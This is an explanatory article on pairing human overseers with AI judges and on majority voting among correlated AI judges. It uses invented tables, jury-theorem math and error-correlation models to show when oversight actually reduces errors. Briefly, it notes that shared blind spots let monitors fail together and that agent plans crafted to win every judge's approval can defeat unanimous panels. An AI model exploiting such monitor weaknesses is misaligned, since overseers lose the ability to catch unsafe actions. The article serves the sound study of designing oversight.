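# When pairing human overseers with AI judgment reduces errors

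## What does it mean for a person and an AI to make fewer errors together?

AI developers rely on people to check what their systems produce. Reviewers look for false statements in chatbot answers, inspect the plans of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) for unsafe actions, and rate outputs to provide training data for later versions. AI systems can now do much of this checking too, and on some tasks they are more accurate than the reviewers. This raises the question of whether a person and an AI system judging the same case make fewer errors together than the more accurate of them would make alone.

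Fact-checking is one example. If a chatbot tells a user that a certain bridge opened in 1932, a human reviewer can search the web and mark the sentence accurate or inaccurate, and a second AI system can do the same. The reviewer is the overseer, the person whose judgment is meant to catch errors, and the second system is the AI judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study of this task that used 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot. Working separately, individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time and the AI judge 87.7% of the time.

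The value of pairing the reviewers with the AI judge depends on whether they make errors on the same sentences. Those two figures measure only accuracy, so the reviewers may still be right about some sentences that the AI judge gets wrong.

### Four outcomes

Suppose an overseer and an AI judge each mark the same 1,000 sentences without seeing the other's verdict. The counts below are invented, but the accuracies are close to those in the Google DeepMind task.

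| | AI judge right | AI judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| Overseer wrong | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The totals show that the overseer is right on 75% of cases and the AI judge on 85%. The two cells where they disagree matter most for pairing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases on which only the person is right the *opportunity*, here 6%, and the share on which only the AI is right the *risk*, here 16%. Taking the overseer's answer instead of the AI's corrects an error in each of the 60 opportunity cases and introduces one in each of the 160 risk cases.

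The *correction rate* is how often the overseer is right when the AI judge is wrong. Here it is 60 out of 150, or 40%. That is far below the overseer's overall accuracy of 75%, because in this example the sentences that mislead the AI judge tend to be hard for people too. Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors an overseer would catch.

An *oracle choice* rule, which picks the right verdict whenever at least one judge has it, would be right on 910 of the 1,000 sentences, all but the 90 that both judges get wrong. Nobody can run this rule, since it needs the answer in advance, but no procedure that chooses between two finished verdicts can do better. It would get 60 more sentences right than the AI judge and 160 more than the overseer. Shi and colleagues show that the room for improvement over the more accurate judge always equals the smaller of opportunity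 and risk.

Their own data provide real numbers for the table. They collected verdicts from 416 people on 3,957 items, ranging from factual questions to agents' plans and deceptive conversations. Small committees of raters, usually three, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so oracle choice would have been right on 78.0%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an opportunity of 8.9% with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and a different mix of tasks.

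Both figures probably overstate the case for pairing on routine work, because both teams looked for tasks that AI had not mastered. Shi and colleagues included a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on it. The opportunity for an overseer to correct the AI can't exceed the AI's error rate. On one set of factual questions that Xu and colleagues left out of their pairing experiments, GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time, so even a flawless overseer could have corrected only 1.7% of the answers.

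### Better than whom?

Return to the invented sentences, and let the overseer see the AI judge's verdict before answering. Suppose the overseer now gets 800 right. Whether that is a success depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Alone | Pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the person alone | 750 | 800 | +50 |
| With the AI alone | 850 | 800 | −50 |
| With the better single judge | 850 | 800 | −50 |

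Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call an improvement over the person alone *augmentation*. They use *synergy* only when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Other researchers call synergy *complementarity*. The pair in the table has augmentation without synergy. If the two solo scores were swapped, making the person the stronger judge, the pair's 800 would beat the AI alone but still fall short of synergy.

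Vaccaro and colleagues describe a real experiment that shows both patterns. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% stayed the same across tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, a large improvement but still worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either people or the AI alone.

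When the AI is the stronger judge, a person can do better than they would alone by following its advice every time, as Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The overseer in the example would get 850 right that way while contributing nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation still matters where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to an AI. But augmentation cannot show that the person's involvement reduced errors. Many experiments cannot show this either, because the researchers did not measure the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team's later review of studies with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), only 171 of 1,955 measured effects included a score for the AI alone.

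The accuracy of "the person alone" also depends on how many people's answers are combined. When Jain and colleagues replaced individual verdicts with a majority vote of several reviewers, human accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6% with no AI involved. In one dataset used by Shi and colleagues, older records gave the unassisted group about seven answers per question, while the groups with AI help had about three. The larger panel voted more accurately, which reversed the apparent effect of AI help until the team removed the older records.

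An even tougher test is whether a person and an AI together make fewer errors than two people or two AIs. A mixed pair may beat a single judge only because two opinions are better than one. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared the combined judgments of a person and an image classifier with those of two people and those of two classifiers.

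### Why overlapping errors matter

*Error correlation* measures how far two judges err on the same cases. At 0, knowing that one judge is wrong tells nothing about the other. At 1, they are always wrong together. (It can also fall below 0, if each tends to be right where the other fails.) Take two judges who are each right on 800 of 1,000 cases:

| Cases both get wrong | Error correlation | Oracle choice |
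|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 960 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 920 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 880 |
| 160 | 0.75 | 840 |
| 200 | 1 | 800 |

The judges' accuracies are identical in every row, but a perfect way of choosing between them would remove four-fifths of the errors in the top row and none in the bottom row. A second judge who fails on the same cases mostly repeats the first, and their agreement may be falsely reassuring because they also agree when both are wrong.

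Xu and colleagues note that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. A less accurate person with different blind spots could therefore be more useful as a second judge than another capable AI. This is one argument for keeping people involved even where AI judges are more accurate.

Some overlap in errors is tolerable. In the first table in this section, the error correlation is about 0.34, and there are still 60 errors for the overseer to fix. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a pair can beat both its members even when both do worse on the same kinds of case. But in the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the more information the person and the AI share, the narrower the range of AI ability within which an assisted person can outperform both the AI and an unassisted person. How much a weaker judge can add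 at a given level of overlap also depends on the gap in accuracy, and can be calculated with algebra.

### Ways of pairing

Steyvers and Kumar give two reasons why a person and an AI together may do no better than the better of the two alone. There may have been too little to gain from pairing them, or the person may not have managed to achieve the gain that was possible. Whether the person manages it depends largely on how the two are paired.

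The most common arrangement is *assistance*, in which the overseer sees the AI's input and then decides. A person made the final decision this way in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024. The input might be a verdict, an explanation, a confidence score, or only the evidence the AI found. Steyvers and Kumar also distinguish advice by when it appears, which can be with the problem, after the person's first answer, on request, or after a delay.

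Assistance changes the overseer's verdicts, and therefore the counts in the table. In the example above, the assisted overseer might be right on 770 of the 850 sentences the AI judge got right, up from 690, but on only 30 of the 150 the judge got wrong, down from 60. The overseer's accuracy would rise while the correction rate halved. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a reviewer who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might even defer every time, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there.

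A second option is for the person and the AI to judge separately and *combine their verdicts later*. When they disagree, the verdicts alone give little basis for choosing between them, so these methods usually add confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had people rate their confidence as low, medium or high, took the classifiers' probabilities, and built a statistical model that puts both on a common scale and estimates how strongly the two are correlated. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applies a model of this kind to people and language models. Such a model has to be trained on past cases with known answers.

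*Routing* sends each case to one judge or the other, for instance to the overseer whenever the AI judge's confidence is low. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same distinction between collaborating within each case and dividing the cases up. Routing can save a good deal of human time, and it can also raise or lower accuracy. If the cases sent to the overseer include 40 that only the overseer gets right and 20 that only the AI gets right, the number of correct judgments rises from the AI judge's 850 to 850 + 40 − 20 = 870. Sending every case to the overseer would gain all 60 opportunity cases but lose all 160 risk cases, leaving 750 correct.

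Finally, *one judge can check the other*. Either the AI judge gives a verdict and the overseer upholds or overturns it, or the overseer goes first and the AI raises objections. As with routing, the net reduction in errors is the number of good reversals minus the number of bad ones. Psychologically, though, checking is closer to assistance, because the checker starts from somebody else's answer.

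Oracle choice sets an upper limit on accuracy only for methods that choose between verdicts the two judges reached separately. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) contrasts such selection with an exchange of information that can produce an answer neither side gave at first. For example, an overseer who reads the web pages the AI judge found might correctly judge a sentence that both would have misjudged alone. Assistance can therefore do better than oracle choice in principle, but it can also lose corrections that separate verdicts would have kept.

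### Right answers and unequal errors

All the numbers so far depend on knowing which verdicts were right. Ferrario and colleagues stress that researchers can establish synergy only afterwards, on cases with known answers. An overseer can't use a finding of synergy directly to decide whom to believe on the case at hand, and past success may not carry over once the AI or the cases change.

The known answers, which in the fact-checking task came from other, more careful human raters, also contain errors. Shi and colleagues required labels to be at least 90% accurate. That is sensible, but it allows an error rate of up to 10%, not far below the 12.7% opportunity they measured. On a true-or-false question, a wrong label makes a case that only the AI got right look like one that only the person got right, so label errors can make opportunity appear where there is none.

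Synergy is also relative. Ferrario and colleagues observe that two poor judges can achieve it by doing less badly together than alone, and that an average gain can hide a loss for some group of cases. Synergy does not account for the time the pair spends, either.

And errors differ in cost. An overseer who approves an unsafe plan has made a miss; one who blocks a safe plan has raised a false alarm. Plain accuracy counts them equally. Shi and colleagues found a case where the difference matters: on detailed unsafe plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with one kind of AI assistance and 84.9% with another, while accuracy on safe plans rose. (The records do not establish that raters were assigned to these conditions at random, so some of the change may reflect who took part.)

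*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses a yes-or-no decision with an explicit cost, where it is best to act once the probability of success reaches that cost. The same reasoning applies to blocking a plan. If a miss does nine times the harm of a false alarm, the overseer should block any plan with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe, even though this will raise many false alarms. Suppose one pair makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms in 1,000 plans, and another makes 40 misses and 20 false alarms. The second pair makes fewer errors, 60 against 100, but does about twice the harm, 380 against 180 when each miss counts as nine false alarms.

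## What does the jury theorem promise when votes are correlated?

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem showing that a majority vote among several fallible judges can make fewer errors than a single judge. The same reasoning now supports a common practice in AI development. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes panels of language models that vote on the quality of another model's answers. Developers expect different models to make different errors, so that the majority corrects them. How well this works depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same answers.

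### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and an odd number of judges settle it by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that the judges err independently and that each has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half. Under these assumptions, a larger panel is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

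If three judges vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512 and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five judges the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine it is right 98.0% of the time.

Size helps because, when *p* is above one half, adding two judges to a panel is more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one. The new judges can change the outcome only if the panel was split by a single vote. In that case the other votes cancel out and one judge holds the deciding vote. The new judges correct the verdict if that judge is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They overturn a right verdict if that judge is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². With *p*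 at 80%, these probabilities are 0.128 and 0.032, so going from one judge to three raises accuracy from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.128 − 0.032 = 0.896, as before. In a very large panel, the law of large numbers ensures that the share of right votes settles close to *p*, and therefore above half.

The theorem assumes that judges are right more than half the time and are equally accurate. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do worse. When judges differ in accuracy, a majority can be less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, even with independent errors. Anyone who knew which judge was best would do better to follow that judge alone.

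### Independence given the truth

Independent judges can still agree often. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of cases even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. Condorcet's theorem requires that, given the true answer, one judge's vote provides no further clue to another's.

Keeping judges apart does not guarantee that their votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but leaves them exposed to common causes, such as the same evidence, concepts, methods, and even noise or heat. For example, two reviewers who have never met can both mark a true sentence false because they consulted the same mistaken web page.

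In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's independence assumption holds only if the truth is the latest cause that all the votes share. Jurors in a courtroom hear the same evidence, so the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. If the evidence is misleading, adding jurors cannot correct the error, however carefully each one reasons.

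Shared difficulty has a similar effect. Imagine 1,000 sentences for fact-checking. For 875 of them the available sources are sound, and each judge is right 90% of the time. For the other 125 the sources are misleading, and each judge is right only 10% of the time. Each judge is then right on 800 sentences overall, the same as before, but the majority does much less well:

| Judges voting | Right, with independent errors | Right, with shared misleading sources |
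|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 896 | 854 |
| 9 | 980 | 874 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 875 |

The judges err independently within each group of sentences, but they are usually wrong on the 125 misleading ones. Across all 1,000 sentences they are usually right, but their errors are correlated. Condorcet's theorem requires both independence and competence, and neither way of describing the task satisfies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, and considers it present in nearly all realistic decisions.

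Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem in 2013 that allows for misleading cases. Larger panels still do better, provided that cases on which judges are 60% accurate are at least as common as cases on which they are 40% accurate, and likewise for 90% and 10% and every other such pair. But the panels' accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither side. In the table, this limit is 875 out of 1,000.

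Copying is another source of correlation. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works through a 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong in which each judge copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. The leader is as accurate as everyone else, and the correlation between any two votes is π². An AI verdict shown to every reviewer could influence votes in the same way.

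The model has a sharp threshold. With judges who are right 80% of the time, a very large panel can overrule a mistaken leader as long as each judge copies the leader less than 37.5% of the time. If judges copy 30% of the time, the correlation between their votes is 0.09 and an unlimited panel is always right. If they copy 40% of the time, the correlation rises only to 0.16, but the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as its leader.

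In 1992 Ladha showed more generally that Condorcet's conclusion still holds for large groups if the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough. Correlation usually makes a majority less accurate, but the effect depends on which errors coincide, not only on the average correlation. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, construct a panel of three in which everyone is right on 50% of cases, exactly two are right on 30%, and everyone is wrong on 20%. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between judges is high, at about 0.52. Yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% that independent judges would achieve.

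### The one-factor model

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which cases range smoothly from easy to misleading. Each judge forms a hidden score for the case:

score = √ρ × *W* + √(1 − ρ) × ε

*W* is the same for all the judges and can represent how misleading the case is. ε is specific to each judge. Both are random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the variation in scores the judges share.

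A judge is right if the score falls below a cutoff, which is set so that this happens with probability *p*. The cutoff is Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, the cutoff is 0.84.

Now consider a single case, for which *W* has some particular value. The judges differ only in their private terms, which are independent, so a very large panel will vote the way each member is more likely than not to vote. Since ε is as often positive as negative, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right if √ρ × *W* alone exceeds the cutoff. Adding judges averages out the private terms but does nothing about *W*. The error rate of an infinitely large majority is therefore the probability of drawing a *W* that high:

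error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

When *p* is 80% and ρ is 0.6, this is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 0.84 / 0.775 (about 1.09), which is 14%. One judge errs 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of equally good judges would remove less than a third of the errors. A ρ of 0.6 is realistic because it is close to the average that Li and Hai estimated for pairs of open-weight models from different families, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

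This ρ is the correlation between the judges' hidden scores. The error correlation defined earlier compares whether each judge was right or wrong, and it is lower because turning a score into a yes or no discards information. For judges who are 80% accurate, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, with both judges wrong on about 99 cases in 1,000. Using 0.37 as ρ in the formula would give an error floor of about 8%, which is far too low.

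Li and Hai also let ρ differ between good and bad cases, since judges might share more errors on faulty computer programs, for example, than on working ones. They tested their approach on 174,384 votes by 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5, on four kinds of checking task. They fitted the models to half of the items and predicted the losses of committees of three to nine judges on the other half. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, a model that assumes independence scored 0.840, a one-factor model 0.906, and a model with a separate correlation for each pair of judges 0.967. The one-factor model is therefore a useful simplification, though the floor is an extrapolation far beyond the committees they tested.

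Li and Hai prove that, in their model, no rule that uses only the votes can eliminate the error floor. A better rule can still help when misses and false alarms aren't equally harmful. Adjusting the number of approvals required to reflect the harm from each reduced the committees' average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on the scale used, even without accounting for the correlations. Accounting for them lowered it only slightly further, to 50.77.

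### Effective votes

A simpler way to express the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. Kohli uses a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation between pairs:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *k*. Correlation between votes multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ, as if the panel had fewer members.

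If φ is 0.4, three judges are worth 1.67 independent votes, nine are worth 2.14, and a hundred are worth 2.46. The number approaches a ceiling of 1/φ, here 2.5, as the panel grows.

The number of effective votes does not by itself determine how accurate the majority is. In the model with an opinion leader, judges who copy the leader 40% of the time have a correlation of 0.16, which limits the panel to about six effective votes, yet its majority is no more accurate than one judge. The formula describes how much the panel's vote share varies, but the majority's accuracy depends on how often that share falls on the wrong side of one half.

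### What agreement and disagreement prove

An overseer has to infer the right answer from a panel's votes. If the judges' errors are independent, each judge is right with probability *p*, and the two answers were initially equally likely, the odds that the majority is right are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power of its margin. For judges who are right 80% of the time, each additional vote of margin multiplies the odds by four. A 3–0 vote gives odds of 64 to 1, or a 98.5% probability, and so does a 6–3 vote. A 9–0 vote gives odds of more than 260,000 to 1.

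When judges share errors, figures that assume independence are far too optimistic. Kohli had nine models, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Some of the gap may come from the answer key, which used the majority view of 100 people, who were divided on many items. The models' unanimous answers were still more reliable than the panel's answers overall, which were right on 72.0% of items.

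More agreement should sometimes even reduce confidence. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also suppose that a few line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect was as likely guilty as not beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. If only one in 10,000 is biased, certainty peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

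Honest witnesses make too many mistakes to keep agreeing for long. Ten of them would all pick out a guilty suspect only about once in 700 line-ups, whereas ten witnesses at a biased line-up would agree about a third of the time. A long run of agreement is therefore a sign of bias. Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

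The same reasoning can apply to judges who check AI output. Suppose half of an agent's plans are safe, each judge classifies plans correctly 80% of the time, and 1% of plans, safe or unsafe, are written in a way that wins every judge's approval. A plan approved by three out of three judges is then 96.6% likely to be safe, while a plan approved by nine out of nine is only 93.5% likely to be safe. This reversal depends on a failure that pushes all the judges towards the same answer. Li and Hai find a milder version when judges' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Approval by all nine members of a committee can then be weaker evidence than approval by only eight.

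Disagreement is normal even in a good panel. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly split if at least two judges are on each side. Twenty independent judges who are each right 90% of the time split on 61% of questions, although their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Nine independent judges who are each right 80% of the time split on 56%. An overseer who dismissed every split panel would discard many reliable verdicts.

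The vote margin should still affect how much the overseer trusts the result. With 14 independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote.

Too little disagreement among judges can be a sign that their votes are correlated. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 judges of that accuracy with a ρ of 0.5. The panels split on 63% of questions, compared with 95% for independent judges, and were unanimously wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million. A developer could therefore compare how often a panel splits with the rate expected under independence. Fewer splits than expected would only suggest correlation, because easy questions and judges of unequal ability can also reduce splits.

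### Two voters have no majority

A human overseer and an AI judge make a panel of two, so any disagreement is a tie. If ties are broken by a coin toss, two equally accurate judges are no more accurate together than either is alone. For example, if each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, both are right in 64% of cases and they disagree in 32%. The coin toss gives the right answer in half of those, which brings the total to 80%.

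When two judges of unequal accuracy settle disagreements by coin toss, their expected combined accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies, however much their errors overlap. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, the overseer was right on 750 and the AI judge on 850. They were both right on 690 and disagreed on 220. Coin tosses would settle half of the disagreements correctly on average, for a total of 690 + 110 = 800, which is 50 fewer than the AI judge gets right alone.

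Agreement between the two is some evidence that a verdict is right. They agreed on 780 sentences and were right on 88.5% of them, slightly above the AI judge's overall accuracy of 85%. If their accuracies had been the same but their errors independent, they would have been right 94.4% of the time when they agreed.

A third vote would break the ties, but its value depends on its source. Li and Hai asked the same models the same questions repeatedly and found a median ρ of 1.00 between runs. A second run of the AI judge would therefore nearly always agree with the first, and the two runs would outvote the overseer on almost every disagreement, including the 60 on which the overseer was right. Recovering some of those 60 requires information beyond the votes.

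## When can a weaker judge improve on a stronger one?

An overseer who is right 70% of the time does much better than guessing, but usually can't improve on an AI judge that is right 80% of the time if both give only a yes or a no. Suppose their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of cases and both are wrong on 6%, so they agree on 62% and there is no choice to make. They disagree on the other 38%, where the AI judge is right on 24% of all cases and the overseer on 14%. Following the AI judge in every disagreement gives 56 + 24 = 80%, the same as using the AI judge alone. Following the overseer gives 56 + 14 = 70%.

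Overlapping errors make disagreements rarer but do not change this result. The share of cases on which only the AI judge is right still exceeds the share on which only the overseer is right by 10 points, because that difference equals the gap between their accuracies. The result is based on the assumptions that good and bad cases are equally common and that each judge errs equally often on both.

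Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman in 1984, worked out the best voting rule for any number of independent judges. The rule weights each vote by log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right. An AI judge that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 and a weight of 1.39, while a human overseer who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. With only these two voters, the AI judge always decides the outcome. Two independent overseers at 70% have a joint weight of 1.69, enough to overrule the AI judge when they agree, and the panel of three is right 82.6% of the time. If the AI judge were 90% accurate, its weight would be 2.20 and the two overseers could not outvote it.

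The share of bad cases works like an extra vote. If only 30% of cases are bad, clearing everything is right 70% of the time, so the base rate has the same weight as a 70% judge who always votes to clear. The most accurate rule for the original pair is then to flag a case only if both judges flag it. This rule is right on 82.6% of cases, compared with 80% for the AI judge alone, although neither judge has improved. When fewer than about 10% of cases are bad, the most accurate rule is to clear everything, even cases that both judges flag. That would be absurd for oversight, which is another reason to weigh misses and false alarms separately.

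### Errors that lean one way

A weaker judge can also help if the judges err more on one kind of case than the other. Take two independent judges who each catch 90% of bad cases but clear only 60% of good ones, with equal numbers of each:

| Rule | Bad cases caught | Good cases cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Both must flag | 81% | 84% | 82.5% |
| Either may flag | 99% | 36% | 67.5% |

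These judges are too suspicious, so requiring both to flag a case misses some additional bad cases but clears many more good ones. If the judges are instead too lenient, catching 60% of bad cases and clearing 90% of good ones, the results of the two rules swap, and letting either judge flag a case gives 82.5% accuracy.

"Either may flag" can also be the better rule for suspicious judges if misses do much more harm than false alarms. In 1,000 cases, half of them bad, the two-flag rule produces 95 misses and 80 false alarms. Letting either judge flag a case produces 5 misses and 320 false alarms. The switch prevents 90 misses but adds 240 false alarms, so it reduces total harm if a miss does more than about 2.7 times the harm of a false alarm.

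A second judge can help even when it is weaker than the first. Suppose the AI judge catches 90% of bad cases and clears 70% of good ones, while the overseer catches 90% and clears 50%. Their accuracies are again 80% and 70%, but requiring both to flag a case now gives 83%. The overseer's flags are weak evidence because half of the good cases also get one. But the overseer clears good cases five times as often as bad ones, which makes its clearances stronger evidence than the AI judge's flags, which bad cases get three times as often as good ones. It can therefore make sense to let a weaker judge's clearances overrule a stronger judge's flags, but not to let its flags overrule the stronger judge's clearances.

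These gains shrink when the judges' errors overlap. For the two suspicious judges, requiring two flags gains 7.5 × (1 − φ) points, where φ is the correlation between their errors, measured separately in the good cases and the bad ones. If φ is 0.4, the gain is 4.5 points.

A developer can make an AI judge more or less likely to flag a case by changing its threshold. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advisers, describes evidence that this tuning helps most when it suits the strengths and weaknesses of the person who decides.

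### Averaging numerical estimates

Some judgments are numbers, such as a forecast or a severity score. Two numbers can be averaged, which gives a weaker judge more room to contribute. The standard result is the *ambiguity decomposition*, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 for ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are combined):

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

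Suppose a database contains 100 faulty records. The overseer estimates 90 and the AI judge 106. Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. Each estimate is 8 away from their average of 98, so the last term is 8² = 64. The squared error of the average is therefore 68 − 64 = 4, far lower than either judge's.

Suppose the overseer says 110 instead. The squared errors are still 100 and 36, but each estimate is only 2 away from their average of 108. The squared error of the average is 68 − 4 = 64, worse than the AI judge's 36. The subtracted term is never negative, so the average's squared error never exceeds the mean of the two squared errors, though it can exceed the smaller one.

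A weighted average can allow for the gap in ability. Suppose neither judge is systematically too high or too low, the stronger judge's errors have standard deviation σ₁, the weaker judge's have a larger standard deviation σ₂, and the errors have correlation ρ. If the weaker judge receives weight *w*, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − *w*)²σ₁² + *w*²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

For a very small *w*, this differs from σ₁² by about −2*w*σ₁(σ₁ − ρσ₂). Adding a little of the weaker judge's estimate therefore reduces the error if **ρ < σ₁/σ₂**, that is, if the error correlation is below the ratio of the stronger judge's error spread to the weaker's. With spreads of 10 and 15, the limit is 0.67:

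| Error correlation | Best weight on weaker judge | Error spread, best weights | Error spread, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | −64% | 8.8 | 12.2 |

The simple average beats the stronger judge only if the correlation is below 0.25, so most of the benefit depends on choosing the weights well. The weight in the last row is negative because, when two judges share nearly all their errors and one exaggerates them, subtracting part of the exaggerated estimate cancels some of the shared error. Using a negative weight in practice would require knowing the correlation very precisely.

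Byun and Wilder derived conditions of this kind for combining human and model forecasts and found that the conditions can be surprisingly strict. Current models did not naturally meet them on a range of real forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err in the opposite direction from people had little effect.

### Why diversity does not always help

People often cite the ambiguity decomposition to explain why diverse groups make better decisions. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the decomposition holds only for squared errors and simple averages. They extend it to several other measures of error, each with its own way of averaging, but diversity is not guaranteed to reduce error when verdicts are simply right or wrong.

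You can't tell how much a panel gains from disagreement by measuring the disagreement alone. Suppose three judges vote 2–1 on a case. If the two are right, the judges' average error rate is one third and the majority makes no error, so disagreement has helped. If the two are wrong, the average error rate is two thirds and the majority is wrong, so disagreement has hurt. Wood and colleagues prove that, for any rule for combining judgments, the difference between the members' average error rate and the group's depends on what the right answers are.

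A more diverse group can also have less able members. Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. The ensemble of small networks was considerably more diverse than the ensemble of larger ones, but the larger networks performed better both individually and as an ensemble. A developer who picks an overseer or a second AI judge only because it disagrees with the first may just be adding errors.

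### Choosing between two answers

When one judge says "safe" and the other says "unsafe", a rule can't average their verdicts and has to choose one. The most accuracy it can gain over the better single judge (the oracle gain) is the smaller of opportunity and risk. If *h* is the overseer's accuracy, *m* the AI judge's, Ω the opportunity and *R* the risk, then the accuracy of oracle choice is *m* + Ω = *h* + *R*. When the AI judge is better, the gain is Ω, which is smaller than *R* because *R* − Ω = *m* − *h* > 0. When the overseer is better, the gain is *R* by the same reasoning.

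Shi and colleagues also show how overlap enters. Let *C* be the share of cases both judges get wrong minus the share they would both get wrong if they erred independently. Then

Ω = *h*(1 − *m*) − *C*
*R* = *m*(1 − *h*) − *C*

Every extra shared error removes one opportunity case and one risk case. In the running example of 1,000 sentences, independent errors would give 112.5 opportunity cases and 212.5 risk cases. The judges share 52.5 more errors than they would if their errors were independent, which leaves the 60 opportunity cases and 160 risk cases in the table at the start.

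*C* equals the error correlation multiplied by √(*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*)), so the oracle gain can be calculated for any pair. For an overseer who is right 75% of the time:

| AI judge's accuracy | Gain with error correlation 0 | With 0.15 | With 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.0 points | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| 85% | 11.3 points | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 7.5 points | 5.6 | 3.6 |

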